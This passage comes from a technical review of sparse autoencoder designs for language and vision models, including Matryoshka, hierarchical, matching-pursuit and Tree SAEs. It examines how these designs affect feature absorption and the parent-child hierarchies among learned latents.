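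loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²

Here x̂_1 uses only the first group of latents, x̂_2 uses the first two groups, and x̂_n uses all the groups. The encoder is the same as in a standard SAE, and so is the extra term that revives latents that never fire.

The standard loss contains only the last of these errors, so a dog latent can stay inactive on corgis as long as a corgi latent compensates. A corgi latent in a later group can't compensate in x̂_1, so a loss that includes all of these errors rises when the dog latent is inactive on corgis.

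In the earlier two-concept example, the parent direction p appears in 10% of inputs and the child direction c in 3%. Suppose the first group has one latent and the whole dictionary has two.

| Order of latents | Error with the first latent | Error with both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent along p, then child along c | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Parent with a hole, then child along p + c | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
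| Child along p + c, then parent with a hole | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct perfectly with both latents, so the standard loss would favour absorption because it is sparser. Under the nested loss, absorption still lowers L0 by 0.03 but adds at least 0.03 of error, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active latent exceeds 1. With a penalty that high, the child latent wouldn't be worth including.

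The nested loss can also preserve a latent for a parent that never appears without a child. In the earlier family, each of five children appears in 2% of inputs, and a standard SAE with enough latents reaches its lowest loss without a parent latent. If the first group has one latent, that group's error is 0.08 when the latent is general and 0.16 when it fires only on one child. Keeping the parent adds 0.10 to L0, so it's worthwhile whenever the penalty per active latent is less than 0.8.

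The protected parent latent still includes some of the child's direction, however. In the two-concept example, the total error falls further, from 0.03 to about 0.024, if the first latent points along p + 0.2c and the second along c − 0.2p. This is a mild form of hedging. A lone latent would include 0.37 of the child's direction, and minimizing the nested loss gives an amount between that and zero.

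### Tests of the nested loss

To see whether training finds such solutions, Bussmann and colleagues built a toy tree of concepts, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A child could occur only when its parent did. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each, and steered both towards the true average of about 1.23 active concepts per input. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten cut-off points in the list of latents at random for every batch instead of using fixed groups. The cut-offs always included the full dictionary and favoured points near the start of the list.

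In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and parent and child latents had very similar directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents fired no matter which of their children was present, and the learned directions matched the true ones with small errors. Both SAEs had the same concept frequencies, number of latents and target L0, so the loss must account for the difference, and the third prediction is false in this toy model.

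SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories showed a similar pattern. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but also had one for female names that still fired on both.

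The largest test used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with nested groups that ended at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
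| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption measure here also counts words on which the main latent fires too weakly, so the rates aren't comparable with those of the original first-letter study. The gap between the two designs is still very large, and the hierarchical design's drawbacks are small, at two points less explained variance and about 50% more training time. Its scores on absorption and related measures stayed stable or improved between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, while those of most other designs got worse.

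This comparison is close to a fair test of the frequency-only account, because it fixed the text, the studied model, the dictionary size and L0. But a low absorption rate shows only that general latents rarely fail to fire where they should, not that the more specific latents are their children. Bussmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluation of absorption relies mainly on first-letter tasks.

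The protection also doesn't cover latents in the same group. If "dog" and "corgi" share a group, every reconstruction contains either both latents or neither, so the training loss penalizes absorption between them no more than in a standard SAE. Random cut-off points reduce this problem because a boundary can fall anywhere, but fixed groups did slightly better in the Gemma evaluations.

### Why the first group still favours common concepts

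The first group of latents is a small SAE, which reduces its error most by representing concepts that are common and strong. General concepts tend to end up there because they are common, not because the nested loss marks them as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes the early latents as drawn towards broad, high-frequency features.

Latents in different groups can fire at very different rates. Cao and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, with an L0 of 80. On an average token, about 56 of the 80 active latents came from the first group of 1,536. A latent in that group therefore fired on about 3.6% of tokens on average, compared with about 0.05% for a latent in the last group.

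A strong child concept can reverse this order. Suppose the child in the two-concept example adds 4c instead of c. A first latent along p then leaves an error of 0.48 in the first reconstruction, while one along p + 4c leaves only 0.07. The first latent will therefore represent the child and include the parent's direction, and a parent latent in the next group can stay inactive on the child's inputs without adding error. So the nested loss prevents absorption only where the parent comes first. Strong children occur in real models, as the latent for "short" in the first-letter study showed.

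According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that separate training runs learn the same ones.

Zaigrajew and colleagues use the name Matryoshka for a different design, which nests sparsity levels instead of groups of latents. The first reconstruction keeps only a few of the strongest latents on an input, and each later one keeps more. Any latent can be among the strongest, so none is permanently set aside as a general one. In the example with p and c, a reconstruction with one active latent is perfect on p + c if the dictionary contains a latent along p + c, but has an error of 1 if p and c have separate latents. By this calculation, nested sparsity levels encourage absorption, unlike nested groups, which discourage it.

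### A small SAE behind each parent latent

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which latent is whose child. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write this relation into the encoder. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of ordinary latents, and each of these has a small SAE of its own that runs only when the top-level latent is active. The reconstruction is a sum over the active parents:

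x̂ = sum over active parents j of [ z_j · d_j + U_j · SAE_j(D_j · x) ]

The first part is the parent's strength z_j times its direction d_j. In the second part, the matrix D_j maps the activation vector into a space of 4 or 8 dimensions, SAE_j selects exactly one of its 16 or 64 child latents there, and U_j maps the result back. Together, the two parts represent a corgi as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Muchane and colleagues take this arrangement from work on how language models represent categories.

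They train it with this loss, plus two small penalties:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 · ‖x − x̂_top‖²

where x̂_top is the reconstruction from the parent latents alone. Without the second term, a parent could end up as a mere switch. Suppose a parent and the chosen child always fire at strength 1. One could then subtract a vector from the parent's direction and add it to each child's contribution, and x̂ would stay the same. The second term removes this freedom by asking the parents to reconstruct as much as they can without their children, much as the first group of a Matryoshka SAE does.

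The gate rules out absorption between a parent and its own children, because a corgi latent under "dog" can't fire unless "dog" does. Another top-level latent can still absorb part of the dog concept, since the top level is a standard TopK SAE.

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 children per parent, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard TopK SAE that needs four times as much computation. Its absorption rate on first letters was lower than the standard SAE's and rose less as the top level grew.

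The reconstruction result is weak evidence about hierarchy, because the comparison doesn't hold sparsity or the total number of latents fixed. Both designs keep 32 top-level latents per input, but the hierarchical SAE adds one child for each, which makes up to 64 active latents. With 16,000 parents and 16 children each, it also has over 250,000 child latents. A standard SAE with the same number of active latents and the same total would be a better control.

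In a more telling experiment, the researchers looked for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for English and French full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight latents that fired most strongly on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight latents in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard one. For French and Spanish, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4. General latents in the new design seem to depend somewhat less on the language, though a large share of the latents still differs in most language pairs.

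The families that Muchane and colleagues display are easy to understand. A latent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", and one for airports has children for American airports and for airport size. Other families are looser. The "marriage" latent has children for engagement and divorce, and the "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is part of the Bay Area rather than an example of it. The gate guarantees that child and parent fire together, but not that the child concept implies the parent concept.

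Many child latents also activate only weakly. The researchers trained a second version on Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. For the word "Queen", the most active parent was a latent for "king", with an activation of about 0.5, but its chosen child stayed close to zero. For "Chicago", a parent for US states had a clearly active child for Midwestern states.

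The researchers discarded rare and meaningless tokens from the unembedding data, and each of the 186,032 that remained appears exactly once. How often people write "Chicago" therefore had no direct effect on the SAE's training, although more vocabulary entries refer to US states in general than to Midwestern ones. The latents had coherent meanings only when the researchers first rescaled the vectors to make all directions vary equally, so a gate alone does not create a sensible hierarchy.

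### Choosing latents one after another

A standard encoder computes all activations at once, so whether a corgi latent fires doesn't depend on how much of the input a dog latent has already explained. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. The encoder starts with a remainder r equal to the input, apart from a constant vector, and repeats three steps:

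1. Find the latent whose direction d_j has the largest product d_j · r.
2. Make that latent active with strength d_j · r.
3. Subtract (d_j · r) · d_j from r.

Each round reduces the squared error by exactly (d_j · r)², so adding latents never makes the reconstruction worse. The part of r that remains is perpendicular to the direction just used. Once "dog" has been subtracted, the next latent has to capture something else, such as what is special about corgis.

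Costa and colleagues aim for a structure they call conditional orthogonality, in which directions on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, but directions on the same level, such as those for two breeds, may overlap. In their view, a standard SAE favours directions that are all nearly perpendicular, whatever the structure of the concepts.

They tested this on 20 synthetic concepts, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The directions of siblings overlapped by a controlled amount. Standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the overlaps but showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children apart, but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE both kept the levels apart and preserved the similarities between siblings when sibling overlap was low or moderate. With strong overlap, it at first did neither,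 and at the extreme it kept the levels apart but lost the similarities.

Hedging is a likely explanation for the Matryoshka result, though Costa and colleagues don't test it. Suppose the parent latent contains a fifth of each of three children's directions. On an input with the first child, a later latent must add 0.8 of that child's direction and subtract 0.2 of each of the other two. Two such latents have a cosine similarity of about −0.39, even if the children's true directions are perpendicular.

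The synthetic test suits matching pursuit because the true parents and children are perpendicular, as the method assumes. The test also doesn't settle whether the method avoids absorption in general. For example, if the input is p + c, the sum of a parent direction and a child direction, and the dictionary has one latent along p and another along p + c, the encoder picks the latent along p + c. It reaches zero error in one round and never activates the parent latent. When the input is p alone, it picks the parent latent. Matching pursuit is therefore compatible with a parent latent that stays inactive when the child is present, and if the number of rounds is tight, skipping the parent frees a round for something else.

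Results on a language model support the same conclusion. When Cao and colleagues trained four designs on GPT-2 Small, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but did much worse than a standard TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. Its latents were also harder to describe than those of the other designs.

In all four vision models they tried, Costa and colleagues found that the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs at the same sparsity. Its dictionaries contained more overlapping directions overall, but the latents active on any one input overlapped less. In CLIP, standard SAEs tended to learn separate latents for pictures and captions, whereas the matching-pursuit SAE had many that responded to both. The design therefore changes what an SAE learns from the same data, but none of these results measures whether a general latent fires with its special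 cases. Costa and colleagues describe the design as a tool for studying certain structures rather than as a superior SAE.

The order of selection also depends on the input, because the encoder starts with whichever direction explains the most of the input vector. It therefore selects a parent before its child only if the parent is the stronger of the two.

### A tree inside the dictionary

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues combines a gate with a nested loss. Its latents form two or four levels, and each latent has a parent on a lower-numbered level or hangs directly from a root that is always on. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active:

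f*_child(x) = f_child(x) if f*_parent(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss sums the reconstruction errors after level 1, after levels 1 and 2, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The gate lets a child activate only when its assigned parent is active, so the parent's activation coverage of the child is always 100%. The nested loss is intended to make the two related in meaning as well.

That second part is necessary because coverage alone can produce false pairs like those in the first section. The meaningless latent that fires on 20% of tokens points close to the direction in which the activations vary most. Other SAEs have such latents too, so any search that uses only coverage will tend to assign them many children. The pairing of a "time" parent with a "politics" child arises for a different reason, because coverage counts every firing above zero, however weak.

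To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child latent fires, and treat the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child concept. The score of a pair is then

score = smaller of (d* · d_child) and (d* · d_parent)

A high score requires both latents to help build the child concept. The very frequent latent ranked only around 20,000th out of 24,576 latents in similarity to d* for its supposed children. The "time" latent scored well with its real children, such as a latent for "Monday", and much lower with "politics".

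The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. For the "Monday" latent, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" lay closer to d* than the "time" latent did. The prefix latent resembles "Monday" only in spelling, and coverage identifies "time" as the parent. In standard TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage tended to meet the reconstruction condition more often, so coverage is informative even though it accepts false pairs.

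One weakness of the condition is that the probe is trained on the child latent's own firings. If that latent fires on the wrong tokens or misses some of the right ones, those errors carry over to d*.

### What the nested loss does to a parent and child

Cao and colleagues also analyse why the nested loss should produce good pairs. Let S_p and S_c be the similarity of the parent's and the child's direction to d*, and suppose the two latents are nearly perpendicular to each other. On an input that contains only the child concept, at strength 1, the best achievable errors are roughly

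standard loss: 1 − S_p² − S_c²

nested loss: 2 − 2·S_p² − S_c²

If the child latent does all the reconstruction (S_p = 0, S_c = 1), the standard loss is 0, even if the parent is unrelated to the child. The nested loss is 1 in that case, because the first level reconstructs nothing.

But the nested loss is lowest when S_p = 1 and S_c = 0, which means the parent has become a latent for the child concept. If the two latents contribute equally, the loss is 0.5. So on these inputs alone, the loss doesn't favor having a general parent and a specific child. The parent stays general only because it also has to reconstruct inputs with its other children, and how much those inputs contribute to the loss depends on how often they occur, so frequency still matters even when the design specifies the tree explicitly.

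Frequency also matters when the algorithm assigns children to parents. A fixed tree would leave many latents under parents that rarely fire, so every few thousand training steps the algorithm moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. Each parent p has a capacity C_p, the total loss on the inputs where it fires. The algorithm assigns places for children one at a time, each to the parent with the largest C_p / (k_p + 1), where k_p is the number of children that parent already has. For example, if three parents start with no children and have capacities of 60, 30 and 10, they receive four, two and none of six places.

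The algorithm uses frequency directly when it assigns children to parents. A parent has a higher capacity for children if it fires often or if the SAE reconstructs its inputs badly, so common parents get more children. Parents that fire less than once in 50,000 tokens can't have any.

In one test with four levels, reallocation brought the share of dead latents close to zero on every level. Without reallocation, 8% of the latents on the third level were dead. Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues also move the remaining dead latents from their parents to the root. They still name dead latents as the main weakness of the design and suggest a softer gate.

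### Results of the Tree SAE

The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, 500 million tokens from the Pile and 24,576 latents per SAE. Cao and colleagues gave each level of the Tree SAE almost the same number of active latents as the corresponding group of a Matryoshka SAE, so the two designs differ mainly in the gate and the moving of children. Both scored much better than the TopK SAE on absorption and splitting, and their scores were similar. The Tree SAE had the best reconstruction of the three.

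For the hierarchy test, the researchers sampled 100 parent latents from the more active half of each dictionary and collected their apparent children. A pair passed if both latents were among the dictionary's five latents closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than Matryoshka, TopK or matching-pursuit SAEs, even when the researchers ignored the tree and searched for pairs by coverage, as they had to do for the other designs. Looking up the pairs in the tree worked slightly better.

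Since the data and the studied model were the same throughout, this is evidence that design affects parent-child relations in a real language model, as well as absorption. However, Cao and colleagues devised the test and the SAE together, and chose the loss to satisfy the test's condition. The result shows that the loss does what they intended, but not whether people would agree that the extra pairs are real parents and children. Some pairs in the tree also still fail the condition.

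Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to divide up the parent's cases instead of repeating each other. Parent and child latents with perfect coverage were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Some of these pairs are probably false. But if the true pairs are also almost perpendicular, searching for families by looking for similar decoder directions will miss them, because a child latent that fires with its parent needs to add only what the parent lacks.

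### What the designs add to frequency

The more common a concept is in the training data, the more an SAE can reduce its loss by representing that concept somewhere. Frequency doesn't determine whether the concept's latent should keep firing when a more specific latent is available, and each newer design adds a rule for this.

| Design | What it supplies | What it leaves to frequency and strength |
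|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | A cost for holes in early latents | Which concepts come early |
| Hierarchical SAE | A fixed parent for every child, which must be active first | Which concepts become parents |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Removal of what one latent explains before the choice of the next | Which directions are worth learning |
| Tree SAE | A gate, a cost for holes and a search for better parents | Which concepts become parents, and how many children each gets |

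Only the gates guarantee co-firing, and they do so regardless of what the latents mean, so even a tree with randomly assigned children would have perfect coverage. The Matryoshka results are more convincing evidence against the frequency-only account because no rule forces general Matryoshka latents to fire alongside specific ones, yet they mostly did on the first-letter task.

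## On the same data, which designs learn a hierarchy?

If frequency alone produced the hierarchy, different SAE designs trained on the same data should learn much the same one. The experiments on newer designs don't settle whether they do, because most research groups tested their own design with their own measures. Grandien and colleagues trained six designs on the same images and scored them the same way. Most of these designs don't record which latents are parents of which, so they first had to infer a hierarchy from how the latents fired.

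### Building a graph from firing patterns

They adapted a method that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, developed for an SAE trained on small patches of images. For each pair of latents, the method computes a weighted form of activation coverage, in which strong firings of the child count for more:

weighted coverage = (child's total strength on inputs where both fire) / (child's total strength on all inputs)

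If the result reaches a chosen threshold, the method draws a link from parent to child. Suppose three latents fire on six images with these strengths:

| Image | Dog latent | Corgi latent | Poodle latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The corgi latent's strengths add up to 12, of which 11 fall on images where the dog latent also fires. The weighted coverage of "corgi" by "dog" is therefore 11/12, or 0.92, while that of "dog" by "corgi" is 11/15, or 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the graph gets a link from "dog" to "corgi" but not the reverse. Plain coverage of "corgi" is only 3/4, but the one miss, image 4, hardly affects the weighted figure because the corgi latent barely fired on it.

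The weights depend on the child's strength, not the parent's, so they would not exclude a false pair like Cao and colleagues' "time" parent and "politics" child, in which the parent fired only weakly.

Wittenmayer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75, the lowest value at which they saw no spurious children. They worked with patches because cows often stand in fields, and a latent for cows might otherwise become a child of one for fields. In their hierarchies, a child can be a part of its parent as well as a kind of it, so "turtle shell" can be a child of "turtle".

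A language model, GPT-5.5, checked the direction of 1,000 links using sample images for each linked pair of latents, with the relevant regions highlighted. It rated both latents coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent-child relation in 376 of those. In 300 of the 376, it chose the same parent as the graph, which gives the reported accuracy of 80%. The model confirmed only 30% of all 1,000 links, so a high coverage score is more useful for finding candidate pairs than for identifying parents and children.

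Grandien and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9. They dropped latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, and latents with more than about 300 children, which often fire on almost everything. They also removed direct links between latents that a longer path in the graph already connected. For example, if "birds" leads to "chickens" and "chickens" to "hens", the graph doesn't need a link from "birds" to "hens".

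### What the graph should satisfy

Coverage is only one property of a good hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues listed seven requirements and gave each a score. The dog latents can illustrate these scores. The first three rows use invented similarity figures, and the other results follow from the strengths above.

| Requirement | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A latent has a clear meaning | Average similarity of the images it fires on, weighted by strength | 0.6 for "dog", 0.8 for "corgi" |
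| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's | 1 for this link, as 0.8 exceeds 0.6 |
| Siblings resemble each other | Similarity between the average corgi image and the average poodle image | 0.85 |
| The parent fires whenever the child does | Activation coverage | 3/4 for "corgi" |
| The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | Share of joint firings on which it does | 2/3 for "corgi" |
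| A parent often comes with a child | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires | 4/5 for "dog" |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's, where a child fires | 0 for "dog" |

The researchers don't expect perfect scores. For example, an image may show a dog of no particular breed, and then the dog latent should fire alone.

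"Similarity" here means the cosine similarity between the vectors that the studied model produces for the images, so these scores don't depend on human judgement. To check the scores, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet, an image collection whose classes people have arranged in a hierarchy. The child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links, which suggests that the specificity score works at least for ordinary objects.

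### Six designs on the same images

The training data was CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. Grandien and colleagues set aside 500,000 images for building the graphs and another 500,000 for scoring them. They trained SAEs on vectors from three image encoders: CLIP; DINOv2, which learned from images without text; and the image encoder of Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model. For Gemma they used fewer images but split each into 280 patches.

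Five of the designs have appeared before: the standard TopK SAE, the Matryoshka SAE with nested groups of latents, the variant with nested sparsity levels, the hierarchical SAE with a small SAE behind each parent, and the matching-pursuit SAE. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into separate groups and penalises activity least in the smallest group. All six had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active on each input at evaluation.

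These are the results on CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Depth 1 is the top level, so latents at depth 3 or more are at least grandchildren.

| Design | Variance left unexplained | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Nested groups | 10.7% | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
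| Hierarchical SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hierarchical SAE has its graph built in, while the other designs' graphs are based on coverage. Among those other designs, the number of latents in the graph ranges from zero to more than half the dictionary. The TopK SAE and the two nested designs reconstruct CLIP's vectors about equally well, but one of the three has 1,147 latents at depth 3 or more and another has two.

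Each concept was equally common in every design's training images, so frequency alone can't explain these differences. It is less clear which part of each design is responsible, because the training settings also differed. The TopK SAE's learning rate was five times that of most other designs, and the hierarchical SAE made 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Neither setting changes how common the concepts are in the data.

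Different random seeds gave graphs of similar size. The TopK count, for example, varied by about 42 latents around its average of 2,120. So separate runs may form similar amounts of hierarchy even though they often learn different latents. The counts don't show whether the same concepts become parents each time.

On the other encoders, nested sparsity again gave by far the largest graph of any design without a built-in one. Its graph had 1,976 latents on DINOv2 and 2,905 on Gemma, compared with 833 and 854 for TopK. Grandien and colleagues conclude that hierarchies are hard to learn mainly because of how SAEs are trained, as long as the encoder's vectors contain enough information.

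### What the latents in each graph mean

The TopK result is the most favourable to the frequency-only account. Nothing in that design requires parents and children, but about a third of its latents were in the graph, 1,880 of them at the second level. The children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were clearly related. However, parents often fired without any of their children, and the firing strengths of parent and child were largely inconsistent.

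Nested groups did worse than TopK on this test. Their graph contained fewer than half as many latents, and children showed no clear tendency to be more specific than their parents. This is surprising given nested groups' very low absorption rate on first letters. Grandien and colleagues suggest that nesting reduces absorption but limits joint firing to rather abstract latents. Even a parent latent that fires on all its cases adds little to a hierarchy if the dictionary has no suitable children for it.

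In the hierarchical SAE, the gate ensured that parents and children consistently fired together, but the children were less specific than their parents in nearly every link. One parent latent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the images that most strongly activated one of its children had no visible theme. The researchers attribute the problem to poor child latents in general. The version for language models had families that were easier to understand, but it also had thousands of parents, compared with only 361 here.

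This failure also shows that rarer features need not be more specific. With 32 of 361 parents active at a time, an average parent fires on about 9% of images. Each active parent selects one of 16 children, so an average child fires on about 0.6%, yet the children were no more specific in meaning than their parents.

Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but produced an empty graph. After picking a latent, it subtracts that latent's contribution, which makes it less likely to pick another with a similar direction. When Grandien and colleagues used a different similarity measure to draw the links, they got a graph of about 500 latents. In that graph, parents fired only 12% of the times their children did, and the child was more specific in 3% of links. On Gemma's vectors, the original method found a single family in two of the three runs.

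### Why nested sparsity gave the deepest graph

The earlier calculation suggested that nesting sparsity levels should encourage absorption, but it included a level with only one active latent. In these experiments, the strictest level allowed 64 active latents, the next 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The eight levels had weights from 8 down to 1 in the loss, so the strictest level had 8/36, or 22%, of the total weight. The other 78% was on reconstructions in which a parent latent could fire alongside its child with little harm to anything else.

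The depth may therefore come from a higher limit on active latents rather than from nesting. This would fit Peng and colleagues' argument that a high limit preserves parent latents. A useful control would be a standard TopK SAE trained with 256 active latents, then cut to 64 for evaluation like the others. Grandien and colleagues don't report one, though they suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

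Some of the families in the nested-sparsity graph make sense. A latent for birds has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also fall under the bird latent, probably because of their wings. Another latent, "pool", covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions as well as images, and the word "pool" applies to all of them. The frequency of each kind of picture wouldn't explain why they share a parent.

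Much of the depth is less meaningful, though. Second-level latents were clearly more specific than first-level ones, but deeper levels added little specificity. About 1,700 latents had a nearly redundant sibling, meaning that both fired on more than half of the images where either fired. By the same measure, the average overlap between siblings was 0.32 with nested sparsity and 0.02 in the TopK SAE. Near-duplicates have high coverage of each other, so a dictionary with many of them can produce a deep graph without many levels of generality.

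### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent latent doesn't fire on some of the child's inputs. The 0.9 threshold excludes pairs in which this happens often. Among the remaining pairs, Grandien and colleagues found a milder problem they call soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

The gradual route to absorption described earlier would produce this effect. Suppose an input contains the parent concept at strength a and the child concept at strength b, with perpendicular directions p and c. A partly absorbed parent latent has the encoder p − δc, where δ is between 0 and 1, so it fires at

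ReLU(a − δ·b)

With a = 1 and δ = 0.4, the parent latent fires at 0.8 when b is 0.5, at 0.6 when b is 1 and at 0.2 when b is 2. Coverage is perfect because it fires every time, but its strength falls by three-quarters while the parent concept stays the same. A "dog" latent would therefore fire most weakly on the clearest corgis, and it would be a mistake to read that as weak evidence of a dog.

The first three images in the example show the same pattern, with the corgi latent rising from 2 to 3 to 6 while the dog latent falls from 5 to 4 to 2. The correlation score for the dog latent would be −1 on these three images alone, but including image 4, where both latents are weak or inactive, raises it to 0.

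The average correlation was positive for every design with a graph on CLIP, but each design also had many families with a negative correlation. Soft absorption affected both the Matryoshka designs, which reduce ordinary absorption, and the hierarchical SAE, whose gate prevents ordinary absorption between a parent and its own children. The gate doesn't prevent soft absorption because it can require the parent to fire but doesn't control how strongly it fires.

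A negative correlation isn't always a fault. As the researchers point out, an image can show an egg clearly while leaving some doubt about whether it is a chicken's. They also normalised the encoders' vectors before training. If this made all the vectors equally long, a stronger child component would limit how large the parent component could be, even without absorption.

### How much coverage would chance produce?

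Activation coverage has a baseline that depends on the parent. If two latents fire independently, the parent fires on the same share of the child's inputs as of all inputs:

expected coverage = P(parent fires | child fires) = P(parent fires)

A parent that fires on 1% of images would have a coverage of about 0.01 over an unrelated latent, and one that fires on 60% would have a coverage of about 0.6. A coverage of 0.9 is therefore 90 times the chance level for the rarer parent but only 1.5 times for the more common one.

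The simplest frequency-only account predicts the same coverage as this baseline, because it uses only each latent's own frequency. Any coverage above the baseline must come from which concepts occur together or from how the SAE represents them.

The 0.9 threshold gives considerable protection against chance matches. With 64 of 6,144 latents active, an average latent fires on about 1% of images, far too few to cover 90% of an unrelated latent's firings. Only very common parents are a problem. If a parent fires on 60% of images and an unrelated latent fires on just 20 images, the minimum for inclusion, the parent has about a 0.4% chance of covering at least 18 of those 20. Among 6,000 such rare latents, that would produce about 20 false children.

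Chance matters more for the score that measures how often a parent fires with at least one of its children, because the chance level rises with the number of children. If each child fires independently on 1% of images, a parent with 16 children will fire with at least one of them 15% of the time, and a parent with 100 children 63% of the time. The average number of children per parent ranged from about 4.5 with nested sparsity to 17 with nested groups, so the chance level differs between designs.

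A frequency-matched baseline would deal with both problems. For each link, one would replace the parent with an unrelated latent that fires about as often and measure coverage again. For the score on children, one would replace each child in the same way. Matching frequency matters because designs distribute activity differently across their latents. For example, if the first 96 latents in a nested-group SAE took 20 of the 64 active places, they would each fire on about 21% of images on average, 20 times the average for all latents.

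None of the relevant studies reports such a baseline:

- Grandien and colleagues give random reference values for clarity of meaning, specificity, sibling similarity and relative strength, but not for coverage or for how often a parent comes with a child.
- Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate 990 linked pairs and 110 random ones. They don't describe the random pairs as matched for frequency. They also excluded every participant who rated a random pair above 3 out of 5, so the random pairs were bound to score low.
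- Zhang and colleagues studied decoder directions rather than coverage. They replaced the true children in word families with children from other families, and none of 500 such reshufflings fitted their theory as well as the real families did. The reshuffling preserved family size where possible, but the researchers acknowledge that their controls don't jointly match word frequency and several other properties.

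A matched baseline probably wouldn't reverse the main result on CLIP, because chance links are rare at a threshold of 0.9 and the differences between designs are large. But it could change how good each hierarchy looks, especially where a few latents fire on a large share of images.

### Larger dictionaries on the same text

Dictionary size is also part of an SAE's design, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* varied it by training eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. All eight used the same 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty. The researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching, and found that some were new and others were duplicates.

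For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Adding all the new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The frequency-only account predicts this if the new concepts are rarer than the old ones, but the researchers didn't measure that.

To handle the duplicates, the researchers grouped similar latents from the two SAEs and swapped whole groups. Single swaps usually increased the reconstruction error but almost always lowered L0. In these groups, the larger SAE's main advantage was that it needed fewer active latents. This supports the view that the sparsity term drives splitting, because more complete coverage of rare concepts would mainly have lowered the error.

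Alternating additions and swaps gradually expanded an SAE from 768 to 12,288 latents, with better reconstruction on average at each stage. But the steps don't form a tree. Some latents in a larger SAE closely resembled several in the smaller one, so the steps combined existing latents as well as dividing them.

As a check, the researchers also compared SAEs of the same size and found a match for 94% of latents. Paulo and Belrose reported only 42% for two random seeds, but they used a stricter test. They matched latents one-to-one, while stitching counts a latent as matched if its decoder direction is close to that of any latent in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose also used TopK SAEs, which agree less across seeds.

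To find out what the combined latents contain, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own and described each of 49,152 directions with about four of them. Here are three of the resulting descriptions:

| Latent in the large SAE | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, fame, German, an initial capital E |
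| Rugby | Sport, an initial R, Ireland |
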